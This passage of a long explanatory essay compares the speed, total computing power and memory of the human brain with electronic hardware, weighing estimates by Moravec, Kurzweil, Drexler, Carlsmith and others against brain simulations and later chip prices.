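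By 2001 processors had become much faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that each connection in the brain performs about 200 calculations per second and called this "about ten million times slower" than electronic circuits. Ten million times 200 is two billion per second, the clock rate of the fastest personal computers that year. He gave the same ratio in *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge.

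His 2005 figure of "several million" is lower than his earlier one, even though computers had become faster, most likely because he used a different figure for the speed of a neuron. A processor of about 2005 ran at three to four billion ticks per second. Dividing that by 1,000 spikes per second gives three to four million, while dividing it by 200 calculations per second gives 15 to 20 million.

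Luo divides a personal computer's ten billion arithmetic operations per second by a neuron's thousand basic operations per second, which gives ten million. Both figures are five times Kurzweil's, so the ratio is the same. The comparison favours the computer, because a processor reaches ten billion operations per second only by carrying out several operations at once in different circuits, whereas the other figure is for a single neuron.

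The clock-rate ratio has hardly changed since 2005. Heat stopped engineers from raising clock rates much further, and most processors still run at two to six billion ticks per second. Since then, computers have gained most of their extra power by performing more operations at once. Kurzweil expected this and told Edge that within fifteen or twenty years computers would be "massively parallel", like the brain.

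### Four delays and four ratios

A signal takes about ten picoseconds to pass through one logic gate, but each clock tick has to be long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of twenty or more gates. A machine's speed advantage over neurons is therefore much larger when measured by the switching time of a single gate than by clock rate.

The distance from one side of the brain to the other is roughly 10 centimetres. A signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel that far along a myelinated axon that conducts at 10 metres per second. On a circuit board, a signal moves at 200 million metres per second and takes half a nanosecond, so it is 20 million times faster. The ratio falls to two million for the fastest nerves, which conduct at 100 metres per second. It rises to 400 million for an unmyelinated axon that conducts at half a metre per second and takes a fifth of a second to carry the signal.

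| What one times | Brain | Machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switching event | 1 millisecond | 10 picoseconds | 100 million |
| Repetitions per second | 1,000 at most | About 4 billion | 4 million |
| Travel over 10 cm | 10 milliseconds | 0.5 nanoseconds | 20 million |
| Using a stored value | 1 millisecond | 100 nanoseconds | 10,000 |

Electronic circuits have their smallest speed lead over neurons in memory delay. A synapse stores its strength where it is used, so the brain spends no time fetching it. A processor usually keeps its data on separate memory chips and waits about 100 nanoseconds, or some 400 clock ticks, for an item to arrive. Engineers avoid much of this wait by keeping recently used data in small, fast memories on the processor and by requesting other data in advance. These methods work poorly when a program needs scattered items in an unpredictable order,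 as a brain simulation does.

### Drexler's electronic brain

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler combined two of these ratios to estimate how fast electronic hardware with the same structure as a brain would think. He considered it almost useless to compare the brain directly with the computers of the time, since the brain does a huge number of things slowly and most computers did one thing very fast. Experimental switches were already a hundred million times faster than synapses, and electronic signals travelled about a million times faster than nerve signals. Because signal travel would limit the device's speed, he used the lower figure and estimated that the device would think about a million times faster than a brain.

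Drexler then calculated that a structure similar to the brain would fit into less than a cubic centimetre. A human brain has a volume of about 1,300 cubic centimetres, so distances inside the device would be about eleven times shorter. This raises its speed advantage over the brain to a factor of more than ten million. Kurzweil also gave a figure of ten million, but he was comparing the speed of existing components, while Drexler was estimating how fast a complete artificial brain would think.

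One can check whether signal speed would allow this. If a machine runs *k* times faster than a brain, it must deliver each signal in 1/*k* of the time the brain takes. With signals of speed *v* and a delay of *t* in the brain, no connection in the machine can be longer than

*L* = *v* × *t* / *k*

If a connection in the brain has a delay of 10 milliseconds, the equivalent connection could be up to 2 metres long in a machine a million times faster, and up to 20 centimetres long in a machine ten million times faster. Drexler's device would fit easily within these limits. A supercomputer with 50 metres of cable between its farthest processors could run connections of that length only 40,000 times faster than a brain does, at most, even if its chips were infinitely fast.

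Heat is a harder problem. Drexler's more cautious design, a million times faster than a brain, was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with cooling channels. It would use 15 megawatts of power and three tons of water a minute. At that speed, it would do a human engineer's yearly work in about ten seconds, since 365 eight-hour days contain about 10.5 million seconds. Because synapses change during learning, Drexler also gave every switch its own tiny computer and molecular machinery to rebuild it. His calculation shows that the speed of electronic signals does not rule out a millionfold lead, but nobody can make the parts the design needs.

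### A hundred steps

In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman argued from the slowness of neurons that the brain must recognise a face or understand a word in about a hundred successive steps. People can do either in a few hundred milliseconds, and a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* contrasts this with the best artificial intelligence programs of the time, which needed millions of steps for similar tasks and were far less general.

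In a tenth of a second, neurons can complete 100 steps in sequence if each takes one millisecond, the fastest a synapse can manage, but only ten if each takes ten milliseconds to allow for the membrane to charge and the spike to travel. A processor running at three billion clock cycles per second completes 300 million cycles in that time. A 1996 experiment by Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot suggests that the brain can do a lot in few steps. They showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained an animal. Electrical activity at the scalp differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, enough time for about fifteen steps of ten milliseconds.

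The same timing limits how much information one neuron can send another. In a tenth of a second, a neuron that fires at up to 100 spikes per second can send zero to ten spikes. If only the number of spikes matters, the receiver can distinguish eleven messages, or log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* also gives a figure of a few bits at most. Neurons therefore cannot send each other anything as complex as a description of a face. The knowledge must be in the pattern of connections, which is why researchers called models of this kind "connectionist".

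### What parallel operation makes up for

The brain needs so few steps because it performs many operations in parallel at each one. Luo's example is a tennis player returning a serve of up to 160 miles per hour. The moving ball activates many receptors in the eye at once, and separate circuits in the retina work out its position, direction and speed in parallel, using only two or three synapses. The brain later sends commands to the legs, trunk and arm, also in parallel.

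Parallel operation also compensates for unreliable parts. A single neuron may represent a quantity to only about one part in a hundred. When a cell averages the signals of *n* neurons whose errors are independent, the error falls by a factor of √*n*, so a hundred neurons give a precision of about one part in a thousand. A computer would have to repeat a noisy measurement a hundred times to get the same improvement, which the brain gets in a single step.

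Whenever Kurzweil called the brain slow, he acknowledged that its many connections compensate by working at the same time. By his figures, the brain has a hundred trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations per second. A single circuit performing two billion calculations per second is ten million times faster than one connection, but it would need ten million seconds, or almost four months, to do what all the connections together do in one second.

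Parallel operation helps only with work that can be divided. Extra neurons are of little use in a long calculation where each step needs the result of the one before. People are slow at such work, and their output in general is also slow, at about ten bits per second by one estimate. The machine's speed advantage is therefore greatest for long chains of simple steps, and much smaller for seeing and moving, where the brain's neurons can work in parallel.

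### Simulated brains, slower and faster than life

Electronic circuits can lose their speed advantage over the brain when they simulate networks of spiking neurons. In 2012 Dharmendra Modha of IBM simulated more than 500 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. Ravindran (2019), in *Building a Silicon Brain*, reports that the simulation used 1.5 million processors and 1.5 million gigabytes of memory, and was still 1,500 times slower than a brain. The neurons were also highly simplified, and their network was not a realistic copy of a brain.

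Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, representing each area by a patch of one square millimetre. They used one graphics processor per area and treated every neuron as a single point without branches. Each second of simulated activity took about 15 seconds to compute. Smaller networks can already run faster than real time on ordinary processors, as Anno Kurth and colleagues showed in 2022 with a model of the tissue under about one square millimetre of cortical surface.

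The physicist Karlheinz Meier's group at Heidelberg University built chips with small electronic circuits whose voltages obey equations similar to those of a neuron's membrane, rather than calculating the neuron's behaviour. The capacitors on a chip are tiny, so they charge far more quickly than a membrane does. The early chip that Ravindran describes runs about 100,000 times faster than a brain, so a process that takes a membrane ten milliseconds takes the chip a tenth of a microsecond.

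| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Speed compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modha's simulation, 2012 | Over 500 billion | Over 100 trillion | 1,500 times slower |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 15 times slower |
| Patch of cortex, 2022 | About 77,000 | About 300 million | Up to about twice as fast |
| BrainScaleS-2, a later Heidelberg chip | 512 | About 130,000 | About 1,000 times faster |
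| Early Heidelberg chip | 384 | 100,000 | About 100,000 times faster |

The fastest networks are tiny, partly because of the number of spikes they must move. If each of the 384 neurons on the early Heidelberg chip fired ten times per second in biological time, the chip would produce 384 million spikes per second of real time. That is manageable for one chip, but a network with as many neurons as a human brain would need more than 200 million such chips, all exchanging spikes at that rate.

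The largest recent simulations have the same difficulty. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly as many as in a human brain, on 11.2 million processor cores of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They based the network on brain scans, which do not show individual synapses. The program therefore generates the synapses by rule and, to save memory, recomputes them when needed. They also describe earlier simulations, including one of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million much more detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, and one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses.

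CerebroSim sustained 24.44 million billion arithmetic operations per second, about 1 per cent of the theoretical maximum of about 2,200 million billion for the part of LineShine it used. Feng and colleagues identify memory and communication as the main obstacles. Messages about spikes averaged 357 bytes, too small to use the network efficiently, and even a single hop across the network takes about a microsecond. They reduced the waiting by taking advantage of the brain's slowness. A spike in the model takes effect only after its biological delay, so the program can send it early while other calculations continue.

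The book behind the website If Anyone Builds It argues that an artificial superintelligence on existing hardware could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. One can get this figure by dividing a ten-million-fold speed advantage by a thousand transistor operations per spike. But this calculation assumes that every neuron has its own circuit and never waits for data. The Heidelberg chips come close to meeting these conditions for a few hundred neurons. In CerebroSim, however, each processor core has to handle about 7,700 neurons in turn and wait for messages from other cores.

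These simulations are weak evidence against fast machine thought in general, since a machine does not have to imitate neurons to think. They do count against estimating a machine's speed of thought by multiplying a brain's speed by the ratio of their component speeds. Nobody has yet run a detailed network with as many neurons as a human brain in real time, let alone faster.

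## How much computing the brain does, and when cheap machines were expected to match it

Billions of neurons work at once, so the brain can do a great deal of computing even though each neuron is slow. Moravec and Kurzweil wanted a figure for the total so they could predict when $1,000 would buy a machine able to do what a brain does, assuming the price of computing kept falling at a known rate. Published totals run from about 10¹³ operations per second to more than 10²¹. The estimators agree fairly well on the number of neurons and disagree mostly about how closely a machine would have to copy them.

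### Moravec's count of neurons

Moravec first estimated the brain's power in 1976, with his own measure of computing power, which counts bits of unpredictable change per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch between firing and not firing every millisecond, whatever the others do. From any given state, the brain can then reach 2 to the power of 40 billion other states within a millisecond, and its power is

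40 × 10⁹ bits / 0.001 seconds = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

This is between 1.5 million and 5 million times his figures for the PDP-10 computer, a ratio he rounded to a million.

A neuron yields a full bit per millisecond only if it is as likely to fire as not in that millisecond, which would mean about 500 spikes per second. A neuron that fires ten times per second fires in only one millisecond out of a hundred, and Moravec's formula then gives about 0.08 bits per millisecond. If all 86 billion neurons in the modern count fired at that rate, the total would be about 7 × 10¹² bits per second, a sixth of his figure. But the formula counts only whether a neuron fired and leaves out most of the computation, which is combining the neuron's thousands of inputs. Most later estimates include that computation, so they are higher.

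In the same essay Moravec made another estimate, based on vision. He treated the million fibres of the optic nerve as an image of a million points. He supposed that the visual cortex is thick enough for a thousand layers of neurons, each applying one simple operation to the whole image. At ten images per second, that makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to an image of 256 by 256 points, so it would have needed 160 seconds for a million points, making it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure to 100,000 because a computer might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

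### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, stopped counting bits and counted computer instructions. He started from the retina, because biologists understood it better than almost any other nerve tissue and because robot programs already did something similar. Each of the million fibres that leave the retina reports on one patch of the image, usually an edge or a movement. Moravec had spent decades on robot vision, and he knew that a program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in a comparable video image. The retina seemed to process about ten images per second. So matching it would take

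1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his figure for the retina, 1,000 MIPS, by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each one. His figure is therefore an estimate of the computing needed to do the brain's job, and copying a brain cell by cell would probably take more.

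A computer may need 10¹⁴ instructions per second to imitate a brain, but a person following a program by hand carries out less than one instruction per second. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) rates people below a millionth of a MIPS at general-purpose calculation.

### Is the retina typical?

The retina does more than detect edges and movement. In 2016 Tom Baden and colleagues recorded from more than 11,000 cells in the mouse retina and found at least 32 types of output, each carrying different information about the image. Some cells respond when an object moves against its background but not when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. The retina also adjusts to both starlight and full sun. A program that did all this would surely need more than 100 instructions for each output.

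Moravec's multiplier has a problem that works in the opposite direction. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. At a typical thickness of a quarter of a millimetre, its volume is about 0.27 cubic centimetres, so a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only about 5,500 times as large. Scaling by the number of neurons instead would give a multiplier of 1,000, based on Moravec's own figures of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain.

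| How one scales up from the retina | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's ratio of sizes | 100,000 times | 10¹⁴ |
| Volume, using the real area of the retina | About 5,500 times | About 5 × 10¹² |
| Number of neurons, using Moravec's counts | 1,000 times | 10¹² |

None of these multipliers is clearly right. Scaling by the number of neurons probably gives too low a figure, because most neurons in the retina are light receptors with few connections, whereas a neuron in the cortex typically has thousands. The brain is not uniform either, since more than half of its neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, each with only about four dendrites. The retina also learns very little, and learning is a large part of what the rest of the brain does.

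Two years later Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" and said he used it only because he had nothing better. The description is fair, since his estimate of 10¹⁴ could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions per second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 200 million × 16,000 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS. This rating applied only to chess, and Deep Blue's general-purpose processors managed about 1,000 MIPS. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess,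 also about 3 million MIPS, which would make the two players evenly matched in power as well as in skill.

The agreement depends entirely on the fraction of one thirtieth, which nobody has measured. If Moravec had guessed one three-thousandth instead, the same match would have implied that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

Later chess programs weaken the check. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a result one would expect from a player rated above Kasparov's best. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second. By Moravec's method that is about 320 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's figure. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, so the comparison is rough, but strength at chess depends too much on the program to be a measure of a brain's computing power.

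### Kurzweil's three figures

In 1999 Kurzweil counted connections. He took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and assumed that every connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is the "20 million billion" that Kurzweil quoted in his talk for Edge.

By 2005 Kurzweil preferred to start, as Moravec had, from programs that do the work of some part of the brain. From Moravec's work on the retina, he got 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who built software models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does would take 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain areas responsible contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so this also scaled up to about 10¹⁴. A group at the University of Texas had simulated 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with 10⁸ calculations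 per second, which comes to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be safe. He thought a machine copying a particular person, with all their memories and habits, might have to model each connection in detail, at about a thousand calculations per signal, and he estimated that this would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

He took the agreement between these methods as evidence that they were right. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three start from a program that does part of a brain region's work, and rely on the assumptions that the program does all of that work and that the rest of the brain is similar. An error in either assumption would affect all three estimates.

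In his 2024 book, Kurzweil argued that the true figure may be 10¹⁴ or lower. The main reason is that most neurons fire far less than 200 times per second, and the brain's energy supply suggests an average nearer to one. Replacing 200 with 1 in his formula reduces the result from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴.

### How much detail a copy needs

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation. They listed estimates of the processing needed at different levels of detail instead of choosing one, and for each level they worked out the earliest year in which a million dollars might buy enough.

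| What the machine models | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Every neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Voltages and channels along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Some participants in the project's 2007 workshop, including Freitas and Ralph Merkle, answered an informal poll on which level of detail would be enough. Most favoured a level between modelling spikes and modelling the chemistry of cells, which differ by a factor of about ten million in the computing they require.

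In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked more narrowly how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He did not require the machine to work in the same way. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy.

The method he trusted most adds up the computation done by the brain's parts, starting with signals crossing synapses. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each spike, this step takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The method then adds the operations needed to determine whether each neuron fires, and their number depends on the model of a neuron one uses.

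| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's model, which follows the membrane's channels | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Artificial network trained to imitate a large cortical neuron | 10 million every millisecond | 10²¹ |
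| Detailed model of the same neuron and its branches | Perhaps 10 billion every millisecond | Perhaps 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith judged that the Hodgkin and Huxley model was probably more than enough, so his range for this part of the work was again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

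The brain also signals in ways other than spikes, but Carlsmith doubted that these would raise the total much. Glia, the cells that support neurons, exchange chemical signals too. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which would be strange if glia did most of the computing. Neurons also release neuropeptides, larger molecules that spread slowly and reach whole groups of cells. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release a single packet of them.

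He gave estimates from the retina less weight, partly because it differs so much from the rest of the brain. He also noticed that experts' answers depended on where they placed the burden of proof. Some start from a simple model that has had some success and want evidence before adding to it, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Neither side can easily convince the other, because nobody has a complete working model of even a small nervous system. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, yet in 2020 no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions.

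Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still consider it an open question how much detail a brain emulation needs. They count a model as an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but it would have to invent any memory the diary left out. They propose to settle how much detail is needed by collecting complete data on worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies and testing which details a model can do without. They also report that the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between processors, rather than raw processing power. Carlsmith's figures leave out both obstacles because he assumed a machine with enough of everything other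 than processing power.

### A network inside a neuron

The most serious challenge to the lower estimates comes from a neuron's dendrites. In the simple models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the sum is large enough. But a stretch of dendrite in a real cortical neuron can produce its own local spike when several nearby synapses are active together, so the cell's response depends on where and when its inputs arrive.

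David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much this matters in a 2021 study. They fed random inputs through more than a thousand synapses into a detailed computer model of one of the largest neurons in the rat cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict the spikes well. When the researchers removed one kind of receptor, which is largely responsible for the local spikes, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculated that a seven-layer version performs about 10 million operations per millisecond for one neuron, or 10²¹ per second for 100 billion neurons.

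This total is too high as an estimate of what a brain-like machine would need, for three reasons. First, most neurons are much simpler than the one in the study, especially the granule cells. Second, the network's size shows how much computing one method of imitation takes, and another method can take less. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same neuron with a model that has fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, about a thousandth as many as the network. At one operation for each of these numbers every millisecond, the whole brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Third, a neuron can be hard to imitate even if not all of its complexity is useful, just as it takes a lot of arithmetic to predict exactly how a cup of coffee swirls.

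Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar total by a different method in 2015. He compared a neuron to a small convolutional network, then the most successful type of artificial network for recognising images. He treated synapses as the network's weights, and local spikes in the dendrites as the step that keeps only the strongest signal in each area. From the number of operations this would take, he estimated the total at about 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He called this a lower bound because it left out glia, learning, and the changes in proteins and genes that neurons also use. He criticised Kurzweil for multiplying synapses by firing rates and ignoring what happens inside the cell.

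The criticism is reasonable, but Dettmers's figure is a lower bound only on the computing his own model needs. He noted that brain simulations usually calculate the spread of charge with an approximation that takes little computing. He chose an operation that takes much more because a network built from it can learn, and another design might do the same job with far less. He also assigned almost all of the computing to the cerebellum, but a person can evidently manage most of ordinary life without one. In 2014 Chinese doctors described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and her speech was slightly slurred, but she was married and had a child.

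On this evidence Carlsmith's range is the most credible, at least for a machine that only has to perform as well as a brain. A faithful copy of a particular brain might well need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more.

### What an error costs in years

In *Information Technology Symposium* (Rothstein, Kurzweil and Weisberg, 2000), a public discussion of Kurzweil's forecasts, the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that it would hardly matter, because being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay his dates by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

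The arithmetic is simple. A thousand is about ten doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles every eleven months or so, a machine a thousand times more powerful costs the same nine years later. In general, an error by a factor of *F* costs

delay = log₂ *F* × doubling time

The doubling time is the weak point in these forecasts. Kurzweil calculates in *The Singularity is Nearer* that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every 16 months.

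| Size of the error | Delay by Kurzweil's reply in 2000 | Delay at the rate since 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 9 years | About 13 years |
| A million | 17 years | About 27 years |
| A billion | 26 years | About 40 years |

The reply is still persuasive, but only if prices keep falling exponentially. Dettmers's figure is about 100,000 times Kurzweil's 10¹⁶, which at the slower rate would delay the date by only about 22 years. Dettmers doubted that prices would keep falling exponentially, because large machines already spent much of their time moving data between processors, and he thought a "singularity" in this century unlikely.

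### Moravec's forecasts and what happened

Moravec made his first forecast in 1976. He believed that $1,000 already bought a machine almost as powerful as a PDP-10, so a million of them, enough to match one brain, would cost a billion dollars. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as manufacturers put processors into washing machines, televisions and cars, and another tenfold in the next five. By 1986, he predicted, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain.

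Moravec's forecast was too high by a factor of about ten thousand. In his later history of computing, he put the PDP-10 at just under 1 MIPS and a typical mid-1980s workstation at about 1 MIPS for $10,000. So in 1986 a million dollars bought the equivalent of about a hundred PDP-10s, not the million he had forecast. A million dollars did not buy that much computing power until about 2000, when personal computers reached 1,000 MIPS. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to about a hundred times that.

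In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Ten years later he raised the target to 10¹⁴ instructions per second but kept the 2030 date, because progress had sped up. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to double every year.

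Moravec also offered an explanation for why artificial intelligence had gained so little from cheaper computing. Between 1960 and 1990, researchers went from machines that cost millions of dollars to workstations that cost $10,000. Their budgets shrank about as fast as prices did, so for thirty years their programs ran at about 1 MIPS, which on his scale is the power of an insect.

Whether his later forecasts came true depends on what one counts. Each core of an ordinary processor carries out one stream of instructions, while a graphics processor applies each instruction to many numbers at once. In Nvidia's designs, a single instruction can make 32 circuits each multiply two numbers and add a third, which counts as 64 floating-point operations. Makers also quote much higher speeds for arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which suits artificial neural networks. The table gives launch prices,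 though shops often charged more. Its speeds for ordinary processors assume that each core completes four instructions per tick at five billion ticks per second.

| Processor | Launch | Price | What one counts | Per second | Per second for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D, 16 cores | 2025 | $699 | Instructions | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 4.6 × 10¹¹ |
| AMD Ryzen 7 9850X3D, 8 cores | 2026 | $499 | Instructions | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
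| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 2025 | $1,999 | 32-bit FLOPs | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 32-bit FLOPs | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹³ |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 16-bit FLOPs | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 4-bit FLOPs | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |

Measured in FLOP/s, Moravec's 1988 forecast came true early. Virginia Tech built a cluster of Apple computers in 2003 that reached 10¹³ FLOP/s for about $5 million, and graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 passed the same speed in 2017. If one ignores the cost of the rest of the computer, his 1998 forecast of 10¹⁴ for $1,000 before 2030 has come true in 16-bit arithmetic and is within a factor of two in 32-bit. But Moravec made his forecasts in instructions per second, and by that measure $1,000 still buys only about 1/200 of the speed he forecast.

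FLOP/s seem the fairer unit here, because Moravec based his estimate on programs that filter images, which is work that graphics processors do well. He also rated Deep Blue's special chips by the ordinary instructions they replaced. But a graphics card does not run every program faster, so it does not meet his description of a general-purpose machine that can take on any task at that speed.

The rate of progress also differs greatly between the two units. Moravec estimated that individual AI programs had 500 MIPS available to them in 1998. The 16-core processor's speed is about 640 times that figure, which means one doubling every three years. The RTX 5080's 32-bit speed is about 110,000 times that figure, or one doubling every 19 months. Moravec's trend continued only for work that can be divided among many circuits.

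### Kurzweil's forecasts and what happened

Kurzweil's forecasts for personal computers were wrong whichever type of operation is counted. In 1999 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. In 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080 cost $699 and performed 3 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought little more than 1/500 of the speed he had forecast. In 2005 he lowered the target to 10¹⁶ and kept the date at around 2020, although his chart of prices pointed to 2025. The RTX 5080 falls short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 180 in 32-bit arithmetic and 11 in 4-bit. It exceeds the 10¹⁴ that Kurzweil now thinks may be enough, but he lowered the target to that level after making the forecasts, so it doesn't make them correct.

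One of Kurzweil's price forecasts can't be checked yet. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If prices keep falling as fast as they have since 2005, $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second in 2032, and far fewer at any higher precision.

Kurzweil was more accurate about supercomputers. In 2005 he predicted that one would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011. By 2023 customers could rent nearly that speed in a single Google A3 virtual machine, whose eight Nvidia H100 processors together perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Kurzweil credits one such virtual machine with 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in that year, but Google advertised that speed for an entire A3 supercomputer.

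The largest machines have now passed the top of Carlsmith's range. The part of LineShine that ran CerebroSim has a theoretical maximum of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, though it sustained only about 1 per cent of that. Dettmers's figure is about 500 times higher than the theoretical maximum.

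## Memory in synapses and in machines

A machine that computes as fast as a brain also needs enough memory to store what the brain knows. Kurzweil counted memory among the machine's clearest advantages, and a computer does recall names, numbers and text more exactly than a person does. But memory also depends on how much it can hold, how quickly it can be read, how long it lasts and how easily its contents can be passed on, and machines lead much more clearly in some of these than in others.

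### One byte per synapse

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a summary of another chapter of *Robot*, placed most of the brain's memory in its synapses. Each synapse can be in a number of distinguishable states, and he supposed that these amount to "one byte's worth", or 256 states. A brain with 100 trillion synapses then holds

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 byte = 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 million megabytes

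He thought this figure plausible because it fitted a rule he had noticed in the history of computing. Machines tended to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, from the first electronic computers, with a few thousand bytes and a few thousand calculations per second, to the supercomputers of 1998, with a trillion of each. At that ratio, a computer needs about a second to run through its whole memory once. Apple's Macintosh of 1984 ran at half a MIPS. With an eighth of a megabyte, it seemed fast but could run only small programs. With one megabyte it was nearly slow, and with four it was intolerably slow.

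Moravec had estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS, so a memory of 100 million megabytes exactly fitted the rule of one megabyte per MIPS. He explained the match by saying that people build computers to respond at a human pace. The match is weak evidence, though, because he had guessed that each synapse stores one byte, and his speed estimate could easily have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

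The rule also fails for the processors that perform most of the computation in artificial intelligence. If each 32-bit operation counts as an instruction, Nvidia's RTX 5080 runs at 56 million MIPS and should have 56 million megabytes of memory, but it has 16,000. Moravec expected such exceptions and mentioned video processors as machines with many MIPS per megabyte. But the price of processing has fallen much faster than the price of memory, so a forecast of speed cannot also serve as a forecast of memory.

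### Kurzweil's two estimates

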